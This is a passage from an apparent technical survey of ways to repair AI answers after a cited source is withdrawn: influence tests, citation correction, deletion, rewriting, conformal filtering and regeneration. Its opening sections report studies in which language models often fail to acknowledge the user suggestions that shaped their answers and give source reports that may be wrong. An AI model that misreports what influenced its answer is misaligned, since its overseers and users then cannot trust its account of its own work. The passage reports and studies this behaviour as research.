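When a user's suggestion influenced the answer, nine of the eleven models named it in at most 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini named influential suggestions more often, but it named those that made no difference almost as often. The models' balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.66. A model may be more willing to name a retrieved document than a user's suggestion, so these rates can't be applied directly to citations.

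Training improved the reports. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on its own responses, changing only the last line to match the result of the removal test. The responses covered users' suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and another AI's answers. On users' suggestions, the balanced accuracies of four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters ranged from 0.49 to 0.80 before training and from 0.85 to 0.90 afterward.

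What the training covered mattered a great deal:

- When they trained one model to acknowledge the suggestion only in its reasoning, it did so with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but its final answer stayed at chance.
- When they trained it on users' suggestions alone, its reports about search results got worse, falling from 0.72 to 0.53.
- With the full training, its reports about passages written to argue for a wrong answer improved from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84.
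- When a prompt contained two pieces of information that pointed to different answers, three fully trained models reached only 0.75 to 0.79.

The training also teaches the model to define influence as the removal test does. If a passage agrees with what the model would have answered anyway, the correct report is "none", even if the model read the passage closely. So a report of "none" after S3's removal would not show that the model had ignored S3.

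In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied how a model produces such a report. They gave four open models a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as the capital of France, and then asked whether the answer had come from the document ("context") or from the model's own knowledge. As a model reads and writes, it stores the results of processing each word in a cache and uses them for every later word. Afendulev and colleagues edited this cache after the model had answered but before they asked about the source.

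Removing the document from the cache or replacing it with another never changed the report, even though the models could quote the replacement. Copying in the stored state of the question and answer from a run with the same wording but a different document changed the report every time. The reports therefore depended on something stored while the models were answering, and rereading the document was not decisive.

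That makes a model's report more than a guess from the current text, but the report may still be wrong. Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which the model gave the expected answer and the expected report, so they did not measure how often reports are right. The stored state may also record only that a supporting document was available. Given a document stating that Paris is the capital of France, the models reported "context" as the source, though they could answer correctly without it.

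It is safer to ask a model which sources it used when it gives the original answer, and to save that report, than to ask after a source has been removed. If S3 is removed from the conversation but the stored state of the answer remains, the model may still report that it used S3. If the service reprocesses the edited conversation from the beginning, it computes a new state without S3, and the study doesn't show what the model would report then.

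### Reading the results after a removal

For now, rerunning the model gives better evidence than asking it where the claim came from. The editor needs the original model, question, sources and settings, and should run each version several times because a model's answers can vary by chance. For C2 in the bridge example, the results would suggest the following.

| Result of the reruns | Likely meaning | What remains uncertain |
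|---|---|---|
| The 40,000 disappears without S3 | C2 depended on S3 | Whether S3 supports the figure |
| It stays without S3, but disappears when every source that gives it is gone | Another source can supply the figure | Which source the model used the first time |
| It stays with no sources at all | The model knows the figure | Whether it used its memory or read S3 |

A claim can come from a source that doesn't support it. Suppose S3 reports 40,000 axles a day and the model misread this as vehicles. Removing S3 would make the figure disappear, so the influence test would correctly show that C2 came from S3, even though S3 never supported it. Conversely, S2 fully supports the year in C1 even if removing S2 changes nothing. Whether a claim can stay therefore depends on whether the remaining sources support it. The influence test helps show how far an error in the removed source may have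 spread and which uncited sources to read next.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined both kinds of evidence by having a model judge whether its own answer was correct from only the sentences with the highest influence scores. Its judgments were much more accurate than when it had the whole text. If the sentences that produced a claim do not support it, the claim deserves more suspicion.

A claim that remains after its source is removed may still repeat that source's error. If a local newspaper copied the 40,000 figure from S3, the figure would stay in the answer after S3 is removed, and the newspaper article would pass a support check. The editor would have to find out where the newspaper got the figure.

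## Deleting, replacing or rewriting the claim

When an editor knows which claims have lost their support, the least disruptive response is a *repair*, which changes only those claims or their citations. The editor can cite a better source, delete the claim, replace it with text from a remaining source, or have a model rewrite it.

If S3 in the bridge example did not exist, S4 would be the only source about traffic. S4 gives only the 2019 figure (32,000 vehicles a day) and the design limit (45,000). The four repairs would then have roughly these effects on C2 and C4.

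| Repair | C2: carries 40,000 vehicles a day | C4: at 89% of its design limit |
|---|---|---|
| New citation | Same words, now citing S4 | Unchanged |
| Deletion | Gone | Gone, if the editor has traced it to C2 |
| Source text | S4's sentence about 2019 traffic | S4's sentence about the design limit |
| Rewriting | "It carried 32,000 vehicles a day in 2019" | "In 2019 it was at 71% of its design limit" |

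Adding a new citation changes the answer the least but gives the worst result here, because S4 doesn't contain the 40,000 figure. Most researchers have tested repairs on answers whose sources were still available, so the correct fact was often there to copy. After a source is removed, that fact may be missing, so repairs could easily do worse than in these tests.

### Attaching a better citation

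Changing only the citation makes sense when another source supports the claim, which seems to be common. In *CiteFix*, Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) studied a question-answering product at Amazon. In one model's answers, about 80% of the facts that the cited document did not support appeared in another document the search had returned.

CiteFix corrects such citations in three steps:

1. A program splits the answer at its citation markers, so that each piece of text ends with its own citations.
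2. It scores how similar each piece is to every retrieved document.
3. It replaces the piece's citations with the highest-scoring documents, keeping the number of citations the same.

Maheshwari and colleagues tried several similarity scores. One of the best and simplest gives 80% of the weight to the words that the piece and the document share, and 20% to the document's relevance to the user's question. It took about 0.015 seconds per piece, compared with 1.6 seconds for asking a language model to choose.

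On the model that gained most, this score raised the share of correctly cited facts by 13.6% relative to the starting level. It raised the share of questions with an acceptable answer by 15.5%, which is at most seven of the test's 50 questions. On another model, which already cited well, the same score lowered both measures, so it must have replaced some correct citations with wrong ones.

The larger danger is that CiteFix cannot leave a piece uncited. Some document always scores highest, so an invented fact gets a citation to the document it most resembles. In the bridge example, C2 shares the words "vehicles a day" with S4, so the program would probably cite S4 for the 40,000. This is post-rationalization by a program, and it makes the answer look repaired. For the model with the 80% figure, pure inventions rose from about a fifth of the unsupported facts before CiteFix to about two thirds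 afterwards, because the program fixed many of the wrong citations but left the inventions in place with citations attached.

A support check after the matching step, like the one in Hasan and colleagues' auditor, would reduce this risk. The order of the steps also matters, because CiteFix gives each piece as many citations as it had before and would give none to a claim whose marker is already gone.

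### Searching for evidence before editing

An editor who finds no support among the existing sources can look for new ones. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, described an early method of this kind, which they call research and revision. It can work on text from any model:

1. A language model writes questions that cover the factual points in the text.
2. A program runs each question through Google Search and keeps the most relevant four-sentence passage from the top five pages.
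3. The model decides whether the passage and the text give the same answer to the question.
4. If they disagree, the model edits the text to match the passage, changing as little as possible. The program rejects edits that change more than 50 characters or half of the text.

In one example, the text dated an Indian government commission's report to 2016, but the evidence dated it to 2015. RARR changed only the year.

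Wording a search as a question can change which sources it finds. When Gao and colleagues searched for a sentence from a text claiming that California produces the most peaches, they found an article that agreed. When they searched for "Which state produces the most peaches?", they found a newer article that named South Carolina. The example doesn't settle which state is right, but a search for a replacement source will probably favour pages that repeat the claim if it uses the claim's own words.

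Gao and colleagues judged the results by two measures, because either one alone is easy to satisfy. *Attribution* is the share of sentences that the evidence fully supports. An editor could raise it to 100% by replacing the whole answer with a copied web page. *Preservation* measures how much of the original survives:

preservation = 1 − (characters changed ÷ length of the original)

If this falls below zero, or if human readers find that the edit changed the text's intent, the score is zero.

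On factual answers from Google's PaLM model, RARR raised attribution from 35.4% to 43.4% and kept the original intent in 90% of cases. An older editing model reached 48.3% but kept the intent in only 16%, often because it compressed the text into one sentence or dropped the later sentences. Gao and colleagues did much better by hand, editing 30 answers until the evidence supported everything while preserving 88% of the text.

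RARR tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence, so an invented 40,000 would stay in the answer if the search found no traffic count for 2024. It can also use evidence about the wrong period. One text correctly named NBC as the original broadcaster of a 1980s television series, but RARR changed this to MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, because it found a web page promoting the series there. In the same way, it might put S4's 32,000 into C2 without mentioning that the figure dates from 2019.

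The third weakness is that RARR corrects a claim without correcting the claims that follow from it. When asked whether Homer Simpson needs two hands to count to five, a model answered that he has five fingers and so needs only one. RARR found that he has four fingers and changed the number, but left the conclusion that one hand is enough, which made the text inconsistent. In the bridge example, RARR would change C2 but leave the 89% in C4.

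Later methods mainly improve speed. *RAC* (2025) splits the answer into individual facts, checks and corrects them, and reduces the delay by up to 40 times compared with earlier methods that correct finished text.

### Three repairs on the same 916 answers

In August 2026, three researchers at Leiden University compared deletion, substitution and rewriting in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They used RAGTruth, a collection of AI answers in which people have marked the passages that the source doesn't support. A detector flagged 916 of 2,700 test answers as containing such passages, correctly in 740 cases and wrongly in 176. It missed another 203 faulty answers, so these were not repaired.

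A program split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims. A verifier, the model Qwen-2.5-32B, estimated the probability that the source supported each one, and the 3,014 claims below 0.5 went to repair. The three methods are nested, meaning that each richer method falls back on the simpler ones:

- **Deletion** removes every claim sent to repair.
- **Substitution** replaces the claim with the fragment of the source that overlaps most with it, and deletes the claim if the fragment fails a check.
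- **Rewriting** has a smaller Qwen model reword the claim. If the new wording fails the check, the program tries substitution and then deletion.

The check looks for numbers, dates and names that aren't in the source, and then runs the verifier again on the new text.

One claim in the test was "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source gave the possible prison sentence but not the arrest date. Deleting the claim removed both details. Replacing it produced "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison", and rewriting it produced "She could face 15 years in prison", so both methods kept the detail that the source supported.

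Substitution did badly on a restaurant description. The program replaced the claim that "the ambiance is classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements" with a complaint from the source that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming". The new sentence passed the support check because it appears in the source, but the check doesn't test whether a replacement is about the same subject as the original claim. Rewriting did better here because it only cut the unsupported second half of the claim.

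Three language models then judged the repaired answers. The last three rows of the table show by how many percentage points each repair reduced the share of answers in which a judge found at least one unsupported passage. *Text retention* is the share of the original answer that the repair keeps.

| | Deletion | Substitution | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims reworded | 0 | 0 | 913 |
| Claims replaced with source text | 0 | 766 | 459 |
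| Claims deleted | 3,014 | 2,248 | 1,642 |
| Text retention | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |
| Reduction, Qwen as judge | 39.2 | 31.7 | 28.4 |
| Reduction, Llama as judge | 26.1 | 22.3 | 20.9 |
| Reduction, Gemma as judge | 4.3 | 2.8 | 1.5 |

All three judges found that every repair method improved the answers, and they ranked the methods in the same order. Deletion removed the largest amount of unsupported content and kept the least text. Rewriting removed the smallest amount and kept the most text, but it still deleted more than half of the claims it received. A system described as rewriting unsupported claims may therefore delete most of them.

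The order is unsurprising because the other methods start from the same list of claims and put back some text that deletion would leave out, which gives a judge more to object to. The judges disagree on the size of the difference. With Qwen as the judge, rewriting achieved about 72% of deletion's improvement while losing about 56% as much text. With Gemma, it achieved only about a third of the improvement. Qwen also chose which claims to repair, so its favourable verdicts partly reflect agreement with its own choices.

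The judges are generally unreliable. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 0.07 to 0.48. Agreement with the human annotations on the unrepaired answers was 0.32 for Qwen, 0.20 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma. Gemma flagged unsupported content in more than 94% of the answers under every condition, which left little room for its ratings to show an improvement.

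The verifier's errors matter more in practice because they determine which claims the reader loses. The Leiden researchers could compare 6,921 of its verdicts with the human annotations. The verifier caught 85.8% of the unsupported claims, but the annotators had marked only 40.1% of the claims it sent to repair as unsupported. Some of these mismatches may come from the program that matched claims to annotations, but the pattern fits the false rejections described earlier for other verifiers.

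As a result, the repairs also changed 83.5% of the 176 answers in which the annotators had found nothing wrong. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each of these answers that it edited. The annotators may have missed some faults. The judges flagged unsupported content in 74% to 98% of these answers before any repair, but this is weak evidence because the judges agree only weakly with people. The data can't show how many edits improved the answers and how many damaged them.

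Nobody rated whether the repaired answers were complete, helpful or readable. Text retention is a poor substitute for such ratings, because the sentence about the menu counts as retained content. The Leiden study can inform a choice between deleting more text and retaining more, but it gives no reason to think that readers would prefer either. Most of its answers were prose descriptions of structured data, such as restaurant listings. Only 134 of them answered questions, and the verifier sent half of the claims in those answers to repair.

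### Why an editor might rewrite anyway

Primer, which sells text-analysis software to defence and intelligence agencies, found that deleting a sentence often leaves an incomplete answer and can change the meaning of the paragraph (*The art of error correction with RAG-V*, 2024). In its example, a user asks whether British special forces are operating in Ukraine. The answer reports that they are, according to leaked American documents, and then gives a Russian allegation that misdescribes who helped whom. Deleting the second sentence would also remove the accurate statement that Britain's defence ministry had not responded.

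Primer's system rewrites only the faulty sentences, then checks the full text again, repeating this until it passes. Most errors need one rewrite, and the most it has ever needed is six. The company reports no human-judged success rates and doesn't mention that each additional attempt gives the verifier another chance to accept a bad rewrite. If a verifier wrongly accepts 20% of bad rewrites, its errors are independent, and the rewriter can produce only bad versions because no remaining source contains the fact, there is a 74% chance that at least one of six attempts will pass. When a claim has lost its only source, it is safer to delete it after one or two failed rewrites.

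Rewriting can also damage correct claims. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may replace a supported clause while fixing the one beside it, and that an automatic check may accept two similar sentences that give different dates. If one sentence contained both C1 and C2, a rewrite of the traffic figure could change the opening year without anyone noticing. A single verdict on the new sentence might miss this change, but comparing the old and new versions claim by claim would catch it.

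The choice of repair may matter less than the Leiden figures suggest. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) compared three repairs (gating, revising and reattributing) on short research briefs, with 63 tasks for each. All three made the briefs more faithful to their sources than the unrepaired draft, by nearly the same amount. They did this by dropping or reattaching the citations of weak claims, but each also lowered citation recall. Every version, including the unrepaired one, scored near 0.19 on the study's measure of trustworthy coverage.

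In longer briefs, showing the model more of each source before it wrote raised faithfulness by 0.135. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that repair adds little when the model never had the right evidence. The model also lacks that evidence after a removal if the removed source was the only one with the fact.

### Deleting claims until a target is met

The Leiden study used a cut-off of 0.5, chosen in advance. With a cut-off of 0.1, the verifier would have wrongly sent 451 fewer claims to repair but missed 83 more unsupported ones. An editor might prefer to specify how reliable the answer should be and use the data to calculate the cut-off.

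*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a method called *conformal factuality*, which repairs answers only by deleting claims. The method adapts a statistical technique called conformal prediction. It first needs a calibration set, a collection of answers whose claims people have already marked as correct or incorrect.

1. A model splits each calibration answer into claims and gives each claim a confidence score.
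2. For each answer, a program finds the lowest cut-off that leaves only correct claims. This lies just above the score of the highest-scoring false claim.
3. The program sorts these cut-offs and picks one of them according to the target.
4. In every new answer, it deletes all claims that score below the chosen cut-off.

If *n* is the number of calibration answers and *α* is the error rate that the editor will tolerate, the program picks the cut-off at position

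⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee is then

P(every remaining claim in a new answer is correct) ≥ 1 − *α*

Suppose nine calibration answers need the cut-offs 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.95, and the target is 80%. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, the program uses the eighth-lowest cut-off and deletes every claim that scores below 0.70.

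A new answer also has a lowest safe cut-off, which is unknown. If the new answer comes from the same mix as the other nine, its cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places when all ten are sorted. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest of the original nine, and in that case 0.70 is high enough to remove every false claim. The guarantee holds for any scoring method, but a bad one makes the program delete more correct claims.

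Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, which answered without sources. The scoring method that worked best counted how often a claim recurred when the model answered the same question five more times. For short biographies, the share of answers with no false claim rose from under a third to about 80%, but the method removed around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 percentage points, and the method removed about a quarter of the claims.

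After a removal, the program has to compute that score without S3. If S3 is still among the sources when the model writes its five extra answers, all five will probably repeat the 40,000, and C2 will get full marks.

The guarantee covers the average over many answers, so a 90% target allows one answer in ten to contain a false claim and doesn't identify which one. It also averages over possible calibration sets. With the small sets that Mohri and Hashimoto used, the share of correct answers typically varied by about 9 percentage points from one set to another. The guarantee also depends on splitting and merging claims without adding or losing anything, and on people marking the calibration answers correctly.

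The method assumes that new answers resemble the calibration answers, which statisticians call *exchangeability*. Of its assumptions, this is the most likely to fail after a removal. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such a failure in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* They gave models reference texts to write from, then replaced some true claims in the answers with plausible false ones. The share of fully correct answers dropped well below the target. When they added the same proportion of false claims to the calibration set, the method met its target again but left far more answers empty.

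Removing S3 has a similar effect, because C2, C3 and C4 all lose their support at once. A cut-off calibrated on answers with all their sources is no longer guaranteed to work. The obvious remedy is to calibrate on answers that are also missing a source, but none of these studies tried it, and the result from Chen and colleagues suggests that it would delete many claims.

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) measured how much is lost in answers that draw on several rounds of searching, using two models and three sets of 60 questions.

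| | No deletion | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with no unsupported claim | 56–76% | 89–91% | 96–97% |
| Claims kept | 100% | 20–60% | 4–31% |
| Answers with any text left | 100% | 32–78% | 10–51% |

The top row is misleading on its own because an empty answer counts as a success, since it contains no unsupported claim. In the most extreme case, GPT-4o mini scored 96.4% on the Google questions, above the 95% target, but fewer than one answer in ten had any text left. Only 71.7% of the answers with text were fully supported.

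Two features of the experiment make deletion look harsher than it needs to be. With 30 calibration answers and a 95% target, the formula gives position 30, so the program always used the strictest cut-off in the set, and a single difficult answer could determine it. The score measures only how closely a claim resembles a retrieved document and how relevant that document is to the question, so, like CiteFix's score, it can be high for a claim that the document contradicts. C2 would still resemble S4 after S3 is gone, so the program could delete C2 only with a cut-off high enough to remove many sound claims too.

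A better score therefore helps more than a stricter target, and it doesn't have to take much computing. Chen and colleagues found that a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another worked at least as well as asking a large language model for a score, with less than a hundredth of the computing.

### Deleting the claims that depended on it

Conformal factuality judges each claim separately, so it can delete C2 and keep C4. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. An answer is *coherently factual* if each claim follows from the claims before it, the question and accepted knowledge.

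A problem about points on a straight line illustrates the difference. The model wrote two expressions for the line's slope, then wrote "setting these equal gives" an equation, which it solved correctly. Later it made an arithmetic mistake. Filtering each step separately removed the mistake, but it also removed the second expression, so "these" referred partly to something missing. The remaining steps were all true, but a reader could not follow the argument.

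To prevent this, GPT-4o draws a graph that links each claim to the earlier claims it relies on. For every possible cut-off, a program drops the claims that look too risky, then goes through the rest in order and drops any that rely on a dropped claim. This is a simple form of the dependency calculation described earlier. The program calibrates its cut-off on the resulting versions, so the guarantee covers both the truth of each step and the coherence of the remaining argument.

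On competition mathematics problems, this method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims. An editor can also delete claims individually, then use the graph to remove any claims that depended on them. This also produces coherent answers, but it tends to delete more claims than the target requires.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues also gave the shortened solutions back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. At the strictest setting, the error rate fell from 28% to 10% when the solutions had been kept coherent by deleting dependent claims, but only to 26% when they had been filtered claim by claim. Deleting the dependent claims first therefore seems to help a model complete an answer, at least in mathematics.

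The method may not transfer well to ordinary factual answers. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried to graph short biographies, the results were nonsensical and contained cycles, because the facts of a person's life mostly don't follow from one another. GPT-4o also struggled with long answers. And the graph treats every linked claim as necessary, so it can't represent a claim that either of two earlier claims would support. The bridge answer contains both separate facts (C1, C2 and C5) and a calculation (C4). A graph with a single link from C2 to C4 would be enough to delete both C2 and C4.

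Both conformal methods can only delete text. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, July 2026) describes a version that corrects the answer while the model is writing it. After each step, a program checks the new claim against physical laws, the claims it has already accepted, and any formulas or images. If the claim fails, the program keeps the accepted claims and prompts the model for a different next step. For example, when a model solving a problem about a sloping surface wrote that the normal force does work, the program rejected that step and had the model continue from the last accepted one. Later steps therefore never build on the mistake, so nobody has to find and delete steps that depend on it.

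On a set of physics problems, the share of scientifically valid output rose from 76.8% to 91.7%, and the share of correct answers rose from 45.8% to 50.1%. Continuous checking without the dependency graph and the specialised scientific checks gave more correct answers (51.8%) but a lower share of valid reasoning (82.4%). Each problem took an average of 53 seconds and about 16 checks. These figures need caution because the paper is inconsistent about some of them, giving GPT-4's accuracy on the same problems as 43.5% in one place and 45.8% in another.

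The idea could also work on a finished answer if the program treated the first claim that lost its support as a failed step. In the bridge example, the program would keep C1, discard C2 and everything after it, and ask the model to continue from S1, S2 and S4. The model would then have to rewrite C5, even though C5 did not depend on S3. The earlier the first affected claim appears, the less of the original answer would be kept.

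## Writing the answer again without the source

Repairing single claims leaves the rest of the answer unchanged, including any sentence that the removed source influenced without a visible trace. *Regeneration* means having the model write the whole answer again without that source, which an editor can do in two ways.

In a *fresh run*, the model receives the question and the remaining sources in a new conversation, without the removed source or the old answer. In a *follow-up message*, the editor tells the model in the old conversation to disregard the source and answer again. The model then usually receives the whole conversation, including the removed source and its first answer.

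If S3 is the removed source in the bridge example, the two methods compare as follows.

| | Fresh run | Follow-up message |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | The question, S1, S2 and S4 | All four sources, the old answer and the new instruction |
| How the 40,000 could return | From model memory or a new search | In the same ways, or from S3 or the old answer |
| Main cost | Facts and wording change throughout | The model may also drop claims that still have support |

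Deleting S3 from the conversation but leaving the old answer there is a poor compromise, because the old answer still contains the 40,000.

### What else a fresh run changes

Generating the answer again can change much more than the editor intended, especially if the system searches again. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) compared the links that search systems returned when they ran the same query more than once. Links that appeared in both runs made up 45% of all the links returned by either run for ordinary search results, but only 18% for Google's AI Overviews. At 18%, two overviews with ten links each would share only about three. The topics covered stayed largely the same.

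*The Wisdom of the Loudest* found that Reddit's AI search was more consistent, with a median overlap of 60%. Repeating a query tended to return either the same posts or substantially different ones, and most of the variation came from the search rather than the writing.

The simplest way to limit these changes is to skip the search and give the model saved copies of S1, S2 and S4. A new search makes sense if the answer needs a replacement for S3, but the system then has to block S3 and any copies of it at other addresses.

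Even with the same documents, the model may choose different facts. It might leave out the year the bridge opened, which still has two sources, or add a claim about tolls that nobody has checked. Every claim in a fresh run therefore needs checking, whereas after a repair the editor has to check only the claims that changed. When every claim is checked, a mediocre verifier will wrongly reject some of the good ones.

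A fresh run also loses the earlier conversation, which the model may need to understand a question like "And how does that compare with 2019?" In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a conversation four models need. They estimated that 36.4% of users' later messages made sense on their own. Deleting the whole history made the answers much worse, but keeping the user's messages and replacing the model's replies with a placeholder lowered quality only modestly. Placeholders suit the removal of a source because they hide the old answer while the user's earlier messages keep the question intelligible. One-sentence summaries of the replies worked better in general, but a summary of the bridge answer might well include the 40,000 figure.

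Research agents that work in many steps can restart partway through. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) describes a system that finds an agent's first faulty step and redoes the work from there, keeping the valid steps before it. In one setting, it repaired 21.8% of failed answers, compared with 13.9% for a competing method. The same approach could work after a removal if the agent's records show when it first read S3. The system would have to discard every later step, since S3 might have influenced any of them.

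### What leaks through a follow-up message

Asking for the rewrite in a follow-up message takes the least effort, but it leaves the material the editor wants to remove in the model's context. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, measured the effect with short statements that a later sentence corrected. In one example, a text put a meeting on Thursday and then corrected the day to Monday. The comparison text also included the word "Thursday", but as the day of a dinner. In eight of nine open models, the earlier statement about the meeting raised the odds of Thursday relative to Monday by a factor of about 2 to 10. In the ninth, it lowered them.

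This shows only that the correction failed to cancel the first statement, not that the models usually answered Thursday. Ding concludes that adding a correction is less effective than removing the text it corrects. The test used simple templates and always supplied the right value. When an editor withdraws S3, no new figure replaces the 40,000, so the old one may be even more likely to stay in the answer.

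Ding then blocked the models' access to parts of the text to see how the old value reached the answer. In six of the nine models, it came through the words after the original statement, including the correction itself. Writing "Disregard S3" therefore seems wiser than writing "Disregard the 40,000 from S3", which repeats the figure.

A claim can also remain because the model repeats it from its own first answer. Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for replies in which GPT-5.2 relied too heavily on earlier replies in real conversations. Claude flagged 104 of 729 replies (14.3%), and 27 of these repeated a false fact from an earlier reply or treated it as true. For the three most common kinds of problem, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and ran the model again. All 96 flagged problems of these kinds disappeared.

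That result rules out conversation length as the main cause, but it is not surprising, because removing the earlier reply leaves no false fact to carry over. It still supports removing the old answer before asking for a new one. GPT-5.2 also seems to treat earlier replies as its own work. In one rerun, it apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" that the researchers had inserted.

A model told to keep something out of its answer may omit the words but still be influenced by them. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models never wrote the secret word they had to hide, but their stories still gave other models clues to it. After a follow-up message, the new bridge answer might omit the 40,000 but still say that traffic is growing strongly, a claim that only S3 supports.

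### Losing claims that still have support

A follow-up message can also make a model abandon a correct conclusion. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested this on ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model first answered a question from a set of facts. A second message then withdrew one or more of those facts and repeated the question, with the first answer still in the conversation.

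In the simplest of the four tasks, the model chooses among three candidates. A candidate with priority wins, and if nobody has priority, the highest score wins. Suppose B has priority and the scores are 7 for A, 9 for B and 5 for C, so the correct answer is B. When the second message withdraws B's priority, the answer is still B, because B has the highest score. In the other version of the task, another candidate has the highest score, so withdrawing B's priority should change the answer.

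The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the ten models. "With reasoning" means the model wrote a brief explanation before its second answer.

| Task | First answer | Answer should stay | Same, with reasoning | Answer should change | Same, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| Tracking a person's location | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
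| Logic puzzles (FOLIO) | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| Facts and rules (ProofWriter) | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

The models' main error was dropping conclusions that still had support. In the candidate task, their initial answers were all correct, but more than half of their later answers were wrong when they should have repeated the original ones. The pattern was similar in both logic tasks. Location tracking was the only task where the models did worse when the answer should change, and brief reasoning closed that gap.

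The 93.1% also overstates how well the models reconsidered the evidence. A model that wrongly excludes B and picks the better of the other two gets the right answer whenever the answer should change. Some of the written explanations show this mistake. After one candidate's priority was withdrawn, two Gemma models treated the candidate itself as withdrawn and chose another for having "the highest score at 774", although the first had 837.

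The logic puzzles show that a model can abandon a conclusion when an irrelevant fact is withdrawn. In a typical example, the model is told that every cat is an animal, that Milo is a cat and that Anna is a teacher, and it concludes that Milo is an animal. Withdrawing the fact about Anna should not change that conclusion. In the bridge example, a similar error would be to drop the opening year after S3, which contains only traffic data, is withdrawn.

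Some models also treated unsupported statements as false. In one ProofWriter case, Qwen3-32B wrote that it could no longer derive a statement and then answered "False" instead of "Unknown". An assistant making the same mistake might write that the bridge does not carry 40,000 vehicles a day, which would be a new claim with no source.

When answering directly in the candidate task, Qwen3-32B kept 97.8% of the answers it should have kept, while two OLMo models kept less than 1%. Size was not the only factor, because an 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept 91.1% and the larger Qwen3-14B only 17.1%. With brief reasoning, Qwen3-14B rose to 97.5%. The average is a poor guide to any particular system, so editors should test the model they use.

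Asking the models to be careful helped less than letting them reason. Park and colleagues told five of the models to judge from the remaining evidence and keep the previous answer if it still had support. Such instructions raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points across the four tasks in cases where the answer should stay. The gain in the candidate task was 8.6 points, but general advice to answer accurately raised accuracy there by 7.0 points, so most of the benefit may have come from prompting the models to take more care.

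Training worked much better. After training on examples from a task, the five models gained between 31.5 and 53.2 points on average in the cases where the answer should stay. Training on the candidate task alone raised scores on the other tasks by only 2 to 6 points, so the models may have learned each task's patterns more than a general way to check what remains.

The study tested small or medium-sized models choosing from fixed answers, and today's leading models probably do better. It also doesn't show how much a fresh run would help, because every second answer came from the same conversation as the first. Editors can still use the result to decide what to check. For example, an editor who has worked out that the opening year is still supported can check that the new answer includes it.

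### When the claim is in the model's memory

Even a fresh run can bring back the 40,000 figure if the model learned it in training. Ideally, the new answer would include a note that the remaining sources contain no recent traffic count. In *When Knowledge Changes*, Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) hold systems that write from retrieved documents to this standard, requiring them to express uncertainty or abstain when supporting evidence disappears. They made more than 28,000 altered versions of such systems' documents and settings, and between 4.9% and 10.2% of these produced a response that broke the paper's rules. That range covers many kinds of change, including irrelevant additions and updated facts, so the failure rate for removed evidence alone could be quite different.

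Models rely on memory even when they don't recite it. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles with invented names, dates and numbers. All nine models they tested reasoned worse about the invented versions, so familiarity with the facts had been helping them. But when the models got an invented version wrong, they rarely gave the real-world answer. Models may therefore follow a document well when it contains the answer. Once S3 is removed, no remaining document contains a 2024 traffic count, so a model has more opportunity to answer from memory.

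Retracted research is a harder case, since the model may have learned a paper's findings without learning that the journal retracted the paper. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three open models without web access. He chose 161 papers that had attracted unusual public attention and that journals had retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Each model was given a paper's title and abstract and had to report whether the paper had been retracted.

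The models recognised only 12% to 18% of the retractions, and all three models got it wrong in 125 of the 161 cases. When they reported a retraction, the reasons they gave were often partly or completely wrong. When they read only the title and abstract of other papers, they raised just 28 false alarms in almost 49,000 usable answers.

A paper may therefore have been retracted even if the model doesn't mention it. In some of the wrong answers, the only reason given was that the abstract did not mention a retraction, so those models may not have searched their memory at all. Because Thelwall supplied the abstracts, the test also doesn't show how often models repeat a retracted finding from memory. A system with web access should look up the paper's status before writing the answer again.

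Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, examined the data used to train AI models. The European Union publishes official corrections to its laws, but the original text stays available. One large public collection of legal training text contained the uncorrected wording in 1,989 of the 2,082 cases Gracia could test (95.5%). A collection of scientific papers contained about 12,200 retracted papers, and for 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

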